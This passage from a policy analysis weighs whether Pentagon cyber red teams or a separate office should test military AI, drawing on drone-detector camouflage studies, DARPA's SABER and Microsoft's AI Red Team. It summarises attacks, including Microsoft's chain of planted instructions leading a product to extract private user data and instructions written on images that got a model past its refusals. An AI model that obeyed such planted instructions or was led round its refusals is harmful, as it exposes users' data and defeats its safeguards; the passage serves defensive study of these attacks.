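This testing could be a poor use of money if real enemies never use optimized patterns. The cropped and blurred phishing images were one sign that attackers prefer simpler methods. NIST also describes how ID.me, an identity verification company, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or presented deepfakes or pictures of someone else. One man allegedly wore wigs to get fake driver's licenses verified.

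The same preference appears in network security. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites earlier research that found no concrete evidence of real attackers evading intrusion detection by using a model's gradients, the calculations behind most optimized attacks. Attackers rarely have the access to a deployed model that they would need to compute its gradients. A military enemy might get that access from a drone that crashes behind its lines with the detector on board.

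Some of the easier routes of attack fall within the cyber organizations' area of work. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that, for an attacker who already has access to the computers, a cyberattack on the AI parts of a system is often more practical than a mathematical one. If most attacks on the drone were cyberattacks, the assessment with 12 findings would be the better investment, and leaving robustness tests until later would do little harm.

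But masks, wigs and tarpaulins are not intrusions either, and a cybersecurity assessment misses them just as it misses optimized paint. The preference for simple methods is a reason for robustness testers to try covering trucks with tarpaulins, mud and nets before they spend a month on optimized patterns. Woo and Lee's results suggest that this would be worthwhile. On the screen, a random pattern on the roof, included as a control, cut the detector's average precision from 56% to 20%, while the optimized one cut it to 6%. Much of the drop came from covering the roof with something unusual, which takes no knowledge of machine learning.

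Field trials of optimized patterns have produced mixed results. Zhang and colleagues concluded that many attacks meant to hide objects are operationally infeasible. Their digital patterns cut detection of a vehicle to nearly zero in three models. When they fixed printed patterns to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone, the effect disappeared above roughly 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. They estimated that hiding something from a high-flying aircraft might take a pattern the size of a football field. Woo and Lee got large drops in confidence at 40 and 60 meters, or about 130 and 200 feet, so 100 feet is not a general limit. But they measured confidence, and a model can still detect a truck when its confidence score is much lower. The two studies suggest that optimized patterns are a plausible threat to small, low-flying drones but a weak one to aircraft at 25,000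 feet.

Published trials also vary in how closely they match real conditions. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) reports real-world tests of vehicle camouflage, but on 1:24 scale model cars. A military that relied on such results could overestimate the danger, because a model car on a table isn't exposed to haze, vibration or mud.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four commercial car models against published attacks designed to hide road signs. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack method and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, although one attack worked every time against a particular function. The low overall rate seems to be partly because the cars remember a sign once they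 have detected it, so an attack has to keep the sign hidden at every moment when the car might detect it.

A drone that remembers vehicles would have the same advantage. Suppose its detector looks at a painted truck ten times, with a 23% chance of finding it each time. If the looks were independent, the chance of missing it every time would be $0.77^{10}$, or about 7%, so the drone would find the truck 93% of the time. Zhang and colleagues used similar reasoning to calculate that a detector would still find a vehicle once every 3.3 seconds of video if the pattern had 99% success. But looks a fraction of a second apart are not independent, because a pattern that fools the detector in one frame will probably fool it in the next. If all ten looks gave the same result, the drone would find the truck only 23% of the time.

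*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) treats the design of the wider system as a defense in its own right and robust models as worth pursuing only in some contexts. The drone's memory is a simple example of such a defense, and a second sensor or an alert operator might add more. The 1,000 pictures test only the detector, so the testers would have to fly the complete drone past painted trucks to learn how much these defenses help and where between 23% and 93% the real figure lies.

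## Can cyber red teams learn to test machine learning models?

Premise 4 of the pragmatic argument is that methods specific to machine learning can survive inside a cyber organization. If the Pentagon told its cyber red teams to attack the drone's detector, they would have to learn to design patterns that fool a model, or bring in people who already can. They would also have to keep doing this work when networks needed their attention. Researchers have argued at length that cyber red teams can do this, but there is much less evidence that any military team has.

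### The case for merging

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) make the fullest version of the argument in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*. They describe AI red teaming as a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red teaming and want the two communities to merge. Sinha and Grimes work at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, whose Pentagon contract funded the paper. The institute has worked on cybersecurity since the Morris Worm, so it has a stake in the answer. The paper carries a standard disclaimer that its views are not the government's.

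They argue that an attacker will exploit whichever weakness is easier, whether it is in a model or in the software around it. Most AI systems consist of one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software, so a team that attacks only the model or only the software is probably not imitating a real enemy.

In the drone example, the enemy might copy the model file from a maintenance laptop, use it to design a roof pattern, and paint that pattern on a truck. A cyber red team working alone would report that outsiders can read a file on the laptop, perhaps as a medium-severity finding. An AI red team without cyber specialists would have to assume how much the enemy knows about the detector, with no way to check. A joint team could steal the file, design the pattern, and show the authorizing official how the theft made the pattern possible.

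The value of a joint team depends on how much stealing the model helps an attacker. In the RAND experiment on attacker knowledge, an attacker who guessed the model's design wrongly did nearly as much damage as one with full access. If the same were true of the drone's detector, securing the laptop would do little to protect it against the painted truck, and a joint team would be useful mainly for discovering this.

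Sinha and colleagues also think AI red teams lack methods and tools that cyber red teams developed long ago. A cyber red team chooses a particular enemy to imitate and writes down that enemy's goals, resources and usual methods. It agrees with the system's owner on rules of engagement, including who hears about the results. Afterwards it reports flaws through coordinated disclosure, telling the affected suppliers privately and giving them time to respond. Its tools come in large collections such as Kali Linux and Metasploit, whereas the open tools for attacking AI are mostly research code that often isn't regularly maintained.

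One of their examples of poor coordination is a method for extracting a language model's training data. Researchers reported it to OpenAI, which patched the weakness, but Google later released models that had the same one. A military could easily repeat this mistake if ten programs started from one published model and only one program learned that the model had a backdoor.

They also answer the objection that nobody can patch a model by pointing out that cyber defenders have lived for years with flaws they cannot remove. Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, has no general fix, and the protocol that directs traffic between the internet's networks is insecure by design and too entrenched to replace. Defenders patch the specific attacks they know about, make new ones harder to carry out, and put other protections around the weak part.

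Sinha and colleagues suggest handling AI weaknesses the same way, with one entry for a class of weakness and separate entries for the attacks that exploit it. The drone's file would have a standing entry for "misses trucks under printed patterns" and a new line for each pattern that worked. This is better than a finding that somebody can mark as closed. The official would still need the detector's robust accuracy, because a list of ten successful patterns doesn't show how often each one works.

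Sinha and colleagues would accept either a cyber red team with added AI specialists or an AI red team with added cyber specialists, which is weaker support for cyber placement than an advocate might want. They think expanding the cyber side's institutions, where possible, would be "easier, faster, and cheaper" than starting from scratch, which is close to premise 3. But they don't say who should command the merged team, and they expect the merger to take considerable research and investment.

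### What the two literatures show

Much of their evidence comes from an earlier review by mostly the same researchers, which compared 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on cyber red teaming. The reviewers recorded which stages of an attack each paper covered. None of the 69 cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component. All 99 AI papers did, but none reported planning the work with the system's owner, scanning for weaknesses or exploiting ordinary software.

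Adversa AI, an AI security company, summarizes the review in *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*. According to the summary, researchers attacked the model directly through its prompts in 93 of the 99 AI papers. Only 1% of the papers examined the training data, and only eight reported responsible disclosure.

The review covered generative AI, such as chatbots, so it is a weak guide to the drone. Researchers have attacked image classifiers for more than a decade, and many probably never called their work red teaming. Both groups of papers may therefore leave out people who print patterns and fly cameras over them.

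Published papers are also a poor sample of what teams do. Suppose the 69 cyber papers were a random sample of cyber red-team jobs, and a share $p$ of all jobs included an attack on an AI component. The largest $p$ that would still give a 5% chance of finding no such job in the sample satisfies

$$(1-p)^{69}=0.05$$

which gives a $p$ of about 4%. But the sample isn't random. A military red team that breaks into a weapon has every reason to keep quiet about it. Academic researchers who write about chatbots often have no system owner to plan with and no network to scan, so it is unsurprising that they skip those stages. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, had already allowed that companies may red team effectively "behind closed doors", and both of them also worked on the later review.

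Both sides of the placement debate can use the result. Someone who favors merging sees that each group has what the other lacks. A critic sees that cyber red teams left models alone, at least in print, and expects that a cyber commander who took over an AI red team would let its work lapse. The counts describe the two groups working separately, so they can't settle what would happen if the groups worked together under one commander.

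### Would cyber practice fit?

Sinha and colleagues also present the opposing view, that software and AI systems differ in kind, so each should have testers who concentrate on its own problems. Some supporters of this view want separate centers for disclosing AI flaws and separate bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report flaws. Others worry that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a young, fast-changing field. A Cloud Security Alliance article based on a panel of AI security experts also describes AI red teaming as fundamentally different from traditional security practice.

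Sinha and colleagues reply that even if the systems differ in kind, they have the same kinds of vulnerabilities, because attackers take the easiest route through both. They add that secure parts can form an insecure system, and that good controls can secure a system built from insecure parts.

This is a good argument for testing the whole drone, but it doesn't deal with the worry about structure. The enemy doesn't care whether a weakness is in the software or the model, but that doesn't make a cyber red team's routine suitable for a weakness measured as a percentage. Elsewhere in the paper, the same researchers describe how models fail in ways that nobody predicted and people often struggle to explain, so they recommend randomized tests and varied environmental conditions. That advice is sensible, but a cyber red team would have to change much of what it does to follow it.

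*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) states the doubt more directly. It says that combining cyber red-team practice with AI concerns assumes the practice transfers, which "may not hold" because AI systems are probabilistic and socially complex. But this is a single sentence in the conclusion, listed among the difficulties with the paper's own proposals, and the paper doesn't test it. Earlier, it urges AI red teams to embrace cybersecurity's decades of experience with testing and reporting.

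The doubt seems right for some cyber practices and wrong for others. A team can choose an enemy to imitate, agree on rules and warn suppliers whether or not the system gives the same answer twice. Probabilistic behavior matters when the team decides whether an attack has worked. A cyber red team only has to get into the ground station once to show that it is vulnerable. If the detector misses one painted truck, the team still has to measure how often that happens. This work is repetitive, requires somebody who understands sampling, and might not appeal to a red team that prides itself on clever break-ins.

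Majumdar and colleagues warn that incident response procedures for ordinary IT may be inadequate for AI failures, because it can take specialist knowledge to tell whether a failure is a security, reliability or safety problem. The crew whose detector keeps missing trucks in one valley would face that difficulty. Some cyber institutions are trying to acquire this knowledge. Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team* announced a team that analyzes AI security incidents and leads research on how to deal with them, which is close to what Waltzman and Szayna had proposed.

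Musser and colleagues describe a workshop held in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out. Participants thought that cybersecurity's existing systems for numbering, scoring and disclosing flaws were probably broad enough for many AI weaknesses, and did not think these were different enough from other flaws to need separate processes. But Musser and colleagues also warn that assessing AI weaknesses takes different expertise from what cybersecurity practitioners have, and that organizations should be careful about repurposing security teams without more training and resources.

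Several participants also thought that AI weaknesses resembled algorithmic bias, in some respects, more than software flaws. Poor data and poor design choices can cause both AI weaknesses and bias. If so, a cyber red team would need to learn from people who study flaws in data sets as well as from people who attack models. The workshop predates today's language models, and its participants held a wide range of opinions, so its advice is best treated as a record of what a well-informed group thought at the time.

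CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, has since put the emphasis on software testing. Its *AI Red Teaming* classes AI red teaming as part of testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which people have used to make software safer for more than four decades, and advises AI evaluators to "avoid reinventing the wheel". This supports reusing old methods, but those methods belong to software testing, and the Pentagon's operational test office could claim them as easily as its cyber organizations could.

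It is also unclear what a cyber red team, or any other team, should learn, because the field has no agreed standard. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks possible projects based on interviews and a workshop with leaders in industry, government and civil society. Specifications for top-tier AI security red teaming came second for cost-effectiveness. Three of the researchers disclose that they work for a company that sells red teaming, but the ranking came from the participants.

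### Microsoft's experience

Microsoft's AI Red Team has its roots in security and learned to attack machine learning models. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team grew out of the company's existing red teaming and became official in 2018. It started with ordinary security flaws and evasion attacks on the machine learning models of the time. Between 2021 and October 2024, it carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products.

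One operation shows what a mixed team can do:

1. The team wrote prompts in a language that is rare in training data, and used them to find the names of functions inside the product's software.
2. It planted instructions in material that the product would read, which made the product write a script that called those functions.
3. It ran the script and extracted private user data.

The first two steps are prompt injection and the last is ordinary data theft. Someone who knew only networks or only language models would have had trouble completing all three. Based on the review's counts, this combination appears to be rare in the literature, but Microsoft was already using it.

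Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that basic techniques often work as well as optimized attacks, and sometimes better. For example, they tested a model that accepts both images and text. It usually refused to produce illegal content when they asked in text, but often complied when they wrote the instructions on an image. This is encouraging for retraining because cyber red team members could learn such techniques much faster than the mathematics of pattern design.

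The drone would be harder to test. Microsoft's testers can usually try a new prompt within seconds, but trying a new roof pattern means printing it, moving it by truck and waiting for a clear day. Microsoft's team began with evasion attacks, but its published lessons are mostly about generative AI and include no field trials with printed patterns.

Microsoft's red team is also describing its own work. It doesn't estimate how many weaknesses it missed, and nobody had a separate AI team test the same products for comparison. It also had help that a military red team might not get. Microsoft's product teams have their own resources to fix what the red team finds. When manual testing became impractical, the red team built an automated tool, PyRIT, to test more. A cyber red team that was already short of people would struggle to find time to build such a tool.

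As Microsoft's team grew, it also shifted from concentrating on application security in 2021 to spending more of its operations looking for harmful content such as hate speech, though it continued its security work. Microsoft had good reason to worry about what its chatbots wrote. But a red team tends to work on its parent organization's concerns, and those of a cyber command are mostly about networks.

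It is hard to say how typical Microsoft is. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of how organizations carry out generative AI red teaming, notes that earlier research concentrated on the models and had not fully examined how AI red teamers work with subject experts, automated tools and users in real workplaces. Military leaders trying to merge two teams would want that information.

### Military teams

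People in the Army's cyber community have already tested AI for at least one program. AFCEA's *Army Cyber Researchers Develop AI Red Teaming Capabilities* describes the work of the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, which supports Cyber Command and Army Cyber Command. The institute helped with AI red teaming for TITAN, an Army system that supplies intelligence for targeting. It was also developing a platform called PROTECT, which runs simulated attacks on a model and reports its weaknesses.

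But these were researchers at a military academy. Nathaniel Bastian, then a division chief at the institute, told AFCEA that the Army Threat System Management Office typically does the Army's red teaming but had never done it "from a counter-AI perspective". He thought developing that capability could take another couple of years and would require training test engineers, giving them easy-to-use tools, and finding the money to do this on a large scale.

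Army cyber research has moved in the same direction. Forecast International's *U.S. Army Cyber Science Looks to the Edges of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a program, funded at about $5.5 million a year, that has turned to the manipulation of machine learning algorithms. The program is meant to protect Army networks, so its results may not apply to a drone's camera.

Other reports about AI and Army red teams are about using AI for cyber work. DefenseScoop reports that Army Cyber Command set up a task force in April 2026 to build AI agents for cyber jobs, and that some of these agents have taken on red-team roles.

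Bastian later moved to DARPA, where he became program manager of Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), an effort to build the missing team. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a schedule of about two years. The team plans for four months, spends nine months on exercises with uncrewed ground vehicles, repeats the process with drones, and uses the remaining time to write up its methods. Cyber Command, the NSA and the operational test office are partners.

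SABER is designed to test something close to premise 4. DARPA (2025) told prospective bidders that its red team would combine physical, adversarial AI, cyber and electronic warfare techniques. The hypothesis is that a team with these techniques can assess battlefield AI more effectively than a team without them. If so, a cyber red team would need to learn about paint, camera angles and radio jamming as well as how to attack models.

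SABER's existence is also evidence that the military could do little of this testing when the program began. DARPA's description acknowledges a "limited ability" to assess deployed military AI for adversarial weaknesses, and says that nobody had practically demonstrated adversarial attacks in operational settings. The public accounts describe the plan but give no results. DARPA is a research agency, so another organization would have to take over the team or copy it. That could be either a cyber organization or a testing one, since Cyber Command and the operational test office are both partners.

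Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute have tried a cheaper exercise on a system much like the drone. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a wargame about a swarm of drones that guards a base's perimeter. A defending team listed the losses it had to prevent and worked backward to the attacks that could cause them. An attacking team did much the same, but with incomplete knowledge of the system.

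The attackers came up with 21 attacks. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of them, and 10 at least partly succeeded. By a rough count, only six targeted what a model had learned. The others included jamming the radio, draining the batteries and stringing up wires less than a millimeter thick for the drones to hit.

The drones left their route to investigate anything ambiguous, so in one successful attack, the attackers created ambiguous signals in one place to draw a drone away from the real threat. The defenders had no countermeasure. This attack does not require computing a gradient, and testing the detector on 1,000 pictures would never reveal it. The result supports Sinha and colleagues' claim that attackers look for the weakest part of the whole system.

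The attackers also proposed wearing printed patterns to hide from the drones' computer vision. The defenders had considered training the model on such patterns and processing its inputs to weaken the patterns' effect. Planning alone could not show which side would win, so Walsh and colleagues recorded the outcome as "practical red teaming required". A cyber organization could probably learn to run this kind of wargame quickly, and it would find weaknesses that a specialist in vision models might overlook. It would still need people who can print the patterns and fly the drones.

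### The weapon-system precedent

Sinha and colleagues are optimistic partly because cyber red teaming has already adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected devices. The Pentagon's nearest precedent is extending cybersecurity to weapon systems. The department spent years protecting its networks before it gave much priority to the computers inside aircraft, ships and missiles.

GAO reported in October 2018 that, between 2012 and 2017, Pentagon testers routinely found serious cyber vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they tested. In one case, two testers needed an hour to get into a system and a day to take full control of it. Testers often used simple methods, such as exploiting poor passwords. Program officials nevertheless believed their systems were secure and dismissed some test results as unrealistic.

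So red teams did learn to attack weapons, which counts in favor of premise 4. Getting anyone to act on the results took much longer. GAO cited one test report in which the program had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment. In March 2020 the Pentagon's inspector general followed up on a December 2012 audit and found that parts of the department still did not consistently fix the problems cyber red teams had found or include the unfixed ones in their plans for later correction.

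GAO looked again in March 2021 and found that weapon programs had more access to cyber experts, more testing and better guidance. But of the five programs whose contracts it examined, three had signed contracts with no cybersecurity requirements. The Army's decision in fiscal 2026 to prioritize old findings over new assessments suggests that the backlog remained.

GAO's 2021 report came about nine years after the first of those tests. If the response to attacks on models followed the same timeline, starting in December 2025, when Congress ordered a policy on AI security, some programs would still be signing contracts in late 2034 that don't require attack tests. This is only a rough guide. The Pentagon might move faster this time because its officials are used to hearing that weapons have cyber weaknesses, and because Congress has asked early for contract rules on AI security.

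The training could take longer, though. A tester who could guess an administrator's password on an office network could try the same thing on a missile system, because both use computers. Cyber red teams have no comparable experience with roof patterns. Bastian's estimate and SABER's schedule both suggest that building a capable team takes about two years, and the Pentagon would need more than one team.

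The precedent weakens premise 3, the claim about time, more than premise 4. It doesn't show that a separate AI office would be faster, because that office would have to persuade the same program managers. A tester who reports that the detector missed 77 of 100 painted trucks should expect the program managers to object that no real enemy would paint its trucks that way.

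## Would a separate AI assurance or red-team office do better?

If cyber red teams need about two years to learn to attack models, an office of specialists might do the work sooner, and its staff would not also have to defend networks. Several people and institutions have proposed such an office, and the Pentagon already has offices that test AI. Those offices have produced useful tools and guidance, but since 2025 they have lost staff, money and rank.

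### The proposals

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence as a temporary body to advise on AI and defense. *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, a chapter of the commission's March 2021 final report, describes attacks on AI as "related to, but distinct from" traditional cyber activities. The commission wanted dedicated red teams to try to break AI systems and make them violate their rules. Because few people had the skills, it suggested that the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence consider pooling these experts in government-wide communities that many AI projects could use.

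The commission also cited a firmer plan, *Building Trust Through Testing* (2020) by Michèle Flournoy (a former under secretary of defense), Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz. They wanted one national AI red team, independent of other organizations, that would bring together military operators, AI researchers, testers and intelligence staff. The NSA, which is now responsible for producing test methods, would have been one of several contributors.

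In *Why the Department of Defense Should Create an AI Red Team* (2021), DeHenre, an Air Force intelligence officer who had studied attacks on models at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, proposed a single team inside the Pentagon. DeHenre expected the team to lack technical skill at first, so it would hire contractors and rely on outside researchers while its military members worked out how an attack would affect an operation. Postings to the team would gradually train specialists, and its selection process might eventually resemble that of the Air Force Weapons School. DeHenre wanted the Pentagon to lead, task and staff the team, arguing that some parts of war should not go to contractors.

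The idea appealed to at least one senior officer. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Lt. Gen. Mary O'Brien, whose Air Force job covered both cyber and intelligence, raised it at a conference and praised DeHenre.

Other proposals would give the work to testers. The National Academies proposed that the Air Force appoint an AI test champion with the authority, money and staff to design new kinds of test. The champion would be someone other than the service's chief data and AI officer, because testing requires its own expertise. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that the Pentagon's chief AI office coordinate adversarial stress tests before deployment and standard safety thresholds for procurement. Such a threshold could give a program office grounds to reject a detector that finds only 23% of painted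 trucks.

DARPA's SABER is a research program, not a permanent office, but it is the only one of these ideas with a schedule and a detailed test plan.

| Proposal | Main job | Staff | Reports to | Power over a system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence | Attack tests for many AI projects | Shared pools of experts | Pentagon and Director of National Intelligence | None named |
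| DeHenre | Find and demonstrate weaknesses, recommend fixes | Contractors at first, then military specialists | The Pentagon, no office named | Unspecified "authorities" |
| National Academies | Air Force test designs for AI | Its own personnel | The Air Force, apart from its chief AI officer | Whatever authority the Air Force grants |
| SABER | Build a red team that others can copy | Contractors, laboratories, military operators | A DARPA program manager | None over fielding |

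None of these proposals clearly lets the team ground the drone, so each team would depend on somebody else's checkpoint.

### The case for a team of specialists

People who can attack machine learning models are scarce, which is a good reason to put them on one team. If ten programs each hire one person to attack models, each person learns from one model and may spend months waiting for the next version. A team of ten could try a pattern that fooled one detector on the other nine. A cyber organization could form the same team, but its members would probably compete for promotion with people who break into networks.

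The Pentagon may also have trouble finding these skills in industry. Bastian, the SABER program manager, told SIGNAL Media that industry's AI red teams concentrate on generative models rather than the older kinds of machine learning used in battlefield systems. The military may therefore have to train its own people to attack models such as its vehicle detectors.

Supporters of a separate office also want the science to determine its methods. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence argued in *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* that traditional testing could not provide enough assurance about AI, and that the government needed an entirely new type of testing. A new office could report robust accuracy, the informative measure, without having to convert it into a severity score for another organization's database.

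An AI test office would also look for failures that involve no attack. Siva Kumar and Anderson, in *AI Security*, describe an experimental Air Force model for detecting missiles that was right about 90% of the time at first but about 25% of the time in field testing. Its training examples showed missiles at an oblique angle, and it failed on vertical ones. A cyber red team would have had little reason to run that trial, since no enemy was involved. When the drone misses trucks in one valley, the cause could be enemy paint or bad light, and the office could test for both in one week on a range.

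The last argument for a separate office is independence from the people who field or authorize systems, and its strength depends on which office gets the job. The chief AI office runs the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI software for command and control, so its testers work for an organization that wants its own products used. The Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem* puts that office, DARPA and the center that manages test resources under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He therefore oversees the rapid delivery of AI, the program building an AI red team, and much of what that team would need for its tests. A cyber organization under the CIO would be outside that chain of command. The operational test office has a better claim to independence than either, because its director reports directly to the secretary and sends Congress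 an annual report.

### Test tools, guidance and crowdsourced red teams

Jane Pinelis led the testing of AI systems at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon set up in 2018. According to Siva Kumar and Anderson, Pinelis had been trying to persuade the Pentagon to take the defense of models more seriously, and the commission's reports helped get the testers more resources. Pinelis later became the Pentagon's chief of AI assurance. There seems to be no public count of the models the testers examined or the failures they found, so their effect on systems in service is hard to judge.

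The chief AI office, which succeeded the center, continued this work. *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), a presentation from the office, then known as CDAO, lists three lines of assurance work: best practices, test tools and program assessments. The office has also published the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, free software for testing models that includes a library for attacking vision models.

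One of the office's aims was to let testers without AI expertise reach roughly an "80-90% solution". This supports premise 4 of the pragmatic argument, since a cyber red team could use the same tools and instructions. But the remaining 10% to 20% may matter most against a skilled enemy. A tester with a standard collection of patterns would probably report that the invented detector finds 61% of painted trucks, without learning that an adaptive attack cuts this to 23%.

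The office also asked outsiders to look for weaknesses through its Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming Assurance Program. Healthcare IT News' *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* reports that the program offered a cash bounty in 2024 for finding unknown risks in language models, starting with open-source chatbots. In a pilot on military medicine, more than 200 clinicians and analysts reported over 800 possible weaknesses and biases, according to the Pentagon. This could be a cheap way to find weaknesses in the headquarters language model. It would work much less well for the drone, because the Pentagon is unlikely to let a crowd attack a secret detector and few volunteers have the truck, drone and test range they would need.

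Testers also have written guidance. The operational test office issued a manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook published two months later, is for a separate group that tests systems still in development. It advises them to measure things like unexpected behavior and whether operators trust a system too much or too little, so that developers can avoid expensive rework.

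These methods may not last long. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) argues that both established and new test methods depend on assumptions about a system's behavior that are less reliable for AI agents because of how agents are designed. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which will use agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing. An AI test office would probably start testing agents with more relevant experience than a cyber red team, but neither would have a settled method.

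### SABER's exercises

DARPA's call for bids, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), says that most experiments give the attacker direct control of a model's inputs and full access to its internals. Those experiments show only the most damage an attack could do, and DARPA wants to know how much of that damage an enemy could do in the field.

Contractors supply the attack techniques and combine them into a toolkit. A government team, which may include researchers from national laboratories and universities, uses the toolkit against systems that other research teams provide. The attackers get no passwords, preinstalled backdoors or copies of the model in advance. DARPA's *SABER Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the attackers will receive different amounts of information about the systems, to show how much access matters. The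 results could help settle whether securing the drone's maintenance laptops would do much to protect its detector.

The attackers may hack into a vehicle to steal its model or change the model's weights, but any damage has to come through the AI, so they may not simply take over the steering. The ground exercise measures how much the attackers reduce an autonomous vehicle's average speed on its way to a goal, and the drone exercise measures how often they make a reconnaissance or strike mission fail. Each exercise lasts nine months and has four experiments of one week each, so the two-year program includes eight weeks of field experiments.

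DARPA scores the red team with this formula:

$$\text{ARTE}=\frac{1}{\theta_P P+\theta_T T+\theta_C C}$$

ARTE stands for AI red team effectiveness. $P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled to between 0 and 1. The $\theta$ terms are weights that sum to 1. The score rises when the team does more damage, works faster or spends less. In each exercise, DARPA wants the score to rise 10% above the first experiment's result by the third month, 20% by the sixth and 40% by the ninth.

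Suppose the team halves a drone's success rate, so that $P$ is 0.5, with $T$ at 0.8 and $C$ at 0.6. If the weights are 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost, the denominator is 0.6 and the score is 1.67. If the team then halves its time and cost, the score rises 41% to 2.35, which is enough to meet the final target even though the drone fails no more often than before. Speed and cost matter because an enemy is more likely to use an attack that is quick and cheap, but the official who authorizes the drone would need to see $P$ as well as the score.

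No SABER results are public so far. DARPA accepted proposals until May 6, 2025, so the 24-month program could not finish before May 2027. SABER concentrates on models that interpret data, such as the drone's detector, and does not cover generative models, such as the language model at headquarters, so even complete success would leave part of the problem unsolved.

The program, the Pentagon's most ambitious attempt at a specialist AI red team, also draws heavily on cybersecurity for its methods and its people. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation to bidders, Bastian (2025) lists the six phases of the Pentagon's cybersecurity testing, from understanding the requirements to a full adversarial assessment, and plans the same six for AI. When a bidder asked whether a team with only offensive cyber skills could compete, DARPA answered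 that it "definitely" could, because the program would combine the winning bidders into one red team.

Bastian also reported that, as of March 2025, no Pentagon organization had proper guidelines for certifying, accrediting and employing AI red teams, or a suitable testing ground. Either a new office or a cyber organization would have to fill those gaps before anyone had reason to rely on its findings.

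### The chief AI office since 2018

The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) says the Pentagon set up the chief AI office's predecessor, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, in June 2018 under the CIO, who also sets cybersecurity policy. That arrangement was close to placing AI in a cyber organization. In December 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of the chief AI office, which would report directly to the deputy secretary. She later said the change was intended to produce an "empowered" office. The Pentagon's leaders evidently thought AI would do better outside the CIO's organization. But the center's main job was to get AI into use, so the move doesn't show that testing had suffered under the CIO.

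The office began to shrink in 2025. MeriTalk describes a wave of departures among its senior leaders and technical staff from the start of the second Trump administration. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon's AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of 'efficiencies'* then reported, citing fiscal 2026 budget documents, that the office had eliminated its technology directorate, which had received more than $340 million in fiscal 2024. That is over twice the $151 million, or 1% of the cyber budget, in the earlier illustration, though the directorate paid for much more than testing. An official at the office said the effect on its mission was minimal because every other directorate had its own technical staff, but would not say where the eliminated directorate's people, duties and money had gone.

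On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the office under Michael, which added a layer between it and the deputy secretary. The Congressional Research Service calls this "an effective demotion". In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it's 'demoting AI'*, Jack Shanahan, who founded the Joint AI Center, said the message to the force was that AI was not a priority. An unnamed former official thought the move might be good if it meant AI had become a normal part of the department's work. CDAO (2025) announced that the change would accelerate the use of AI.

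It is less clear what happened to the assurance staff. The February 2025 organization chart from CDAO (2025) included a deputy for acquisition and assurance. A later CDAO leadership page listed deputies for policy and for three mission areas (warfighting, intelligence and enterprise) but none for assurance. The testers may have left or may now work for one of those deputies. GAO found that the office had trouble staffing its Responsible AI program, which suggests that it lacks at least some of the people who would do this work.

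The public now has even less information about the office. It became the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The name follows a presidential order. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) explains that the order defines the new term as covering the same technologies as the old one. The Pentagon said existing programs would continue. But Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's new website named only its head, Cameron Stanley, and principal deputy, Andrew Mapes. An anonymous source told Vincent that several other senior positions were empty.

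The remaining leaders talk mostly about delivering AI. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Mapes emphasized good data management and the infrastructure to support more AI. The November announcement describes the office's responsibility as getting the technology to the armed forces "at speed and scale", and does not mention testing. Congress still expects the office to lead the team writing an assessment framework for models, and the House bill would also have it organize attack tests on shared platforms. The office would take on that work with fewer senior people than it had in 2024.

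### The operational test office

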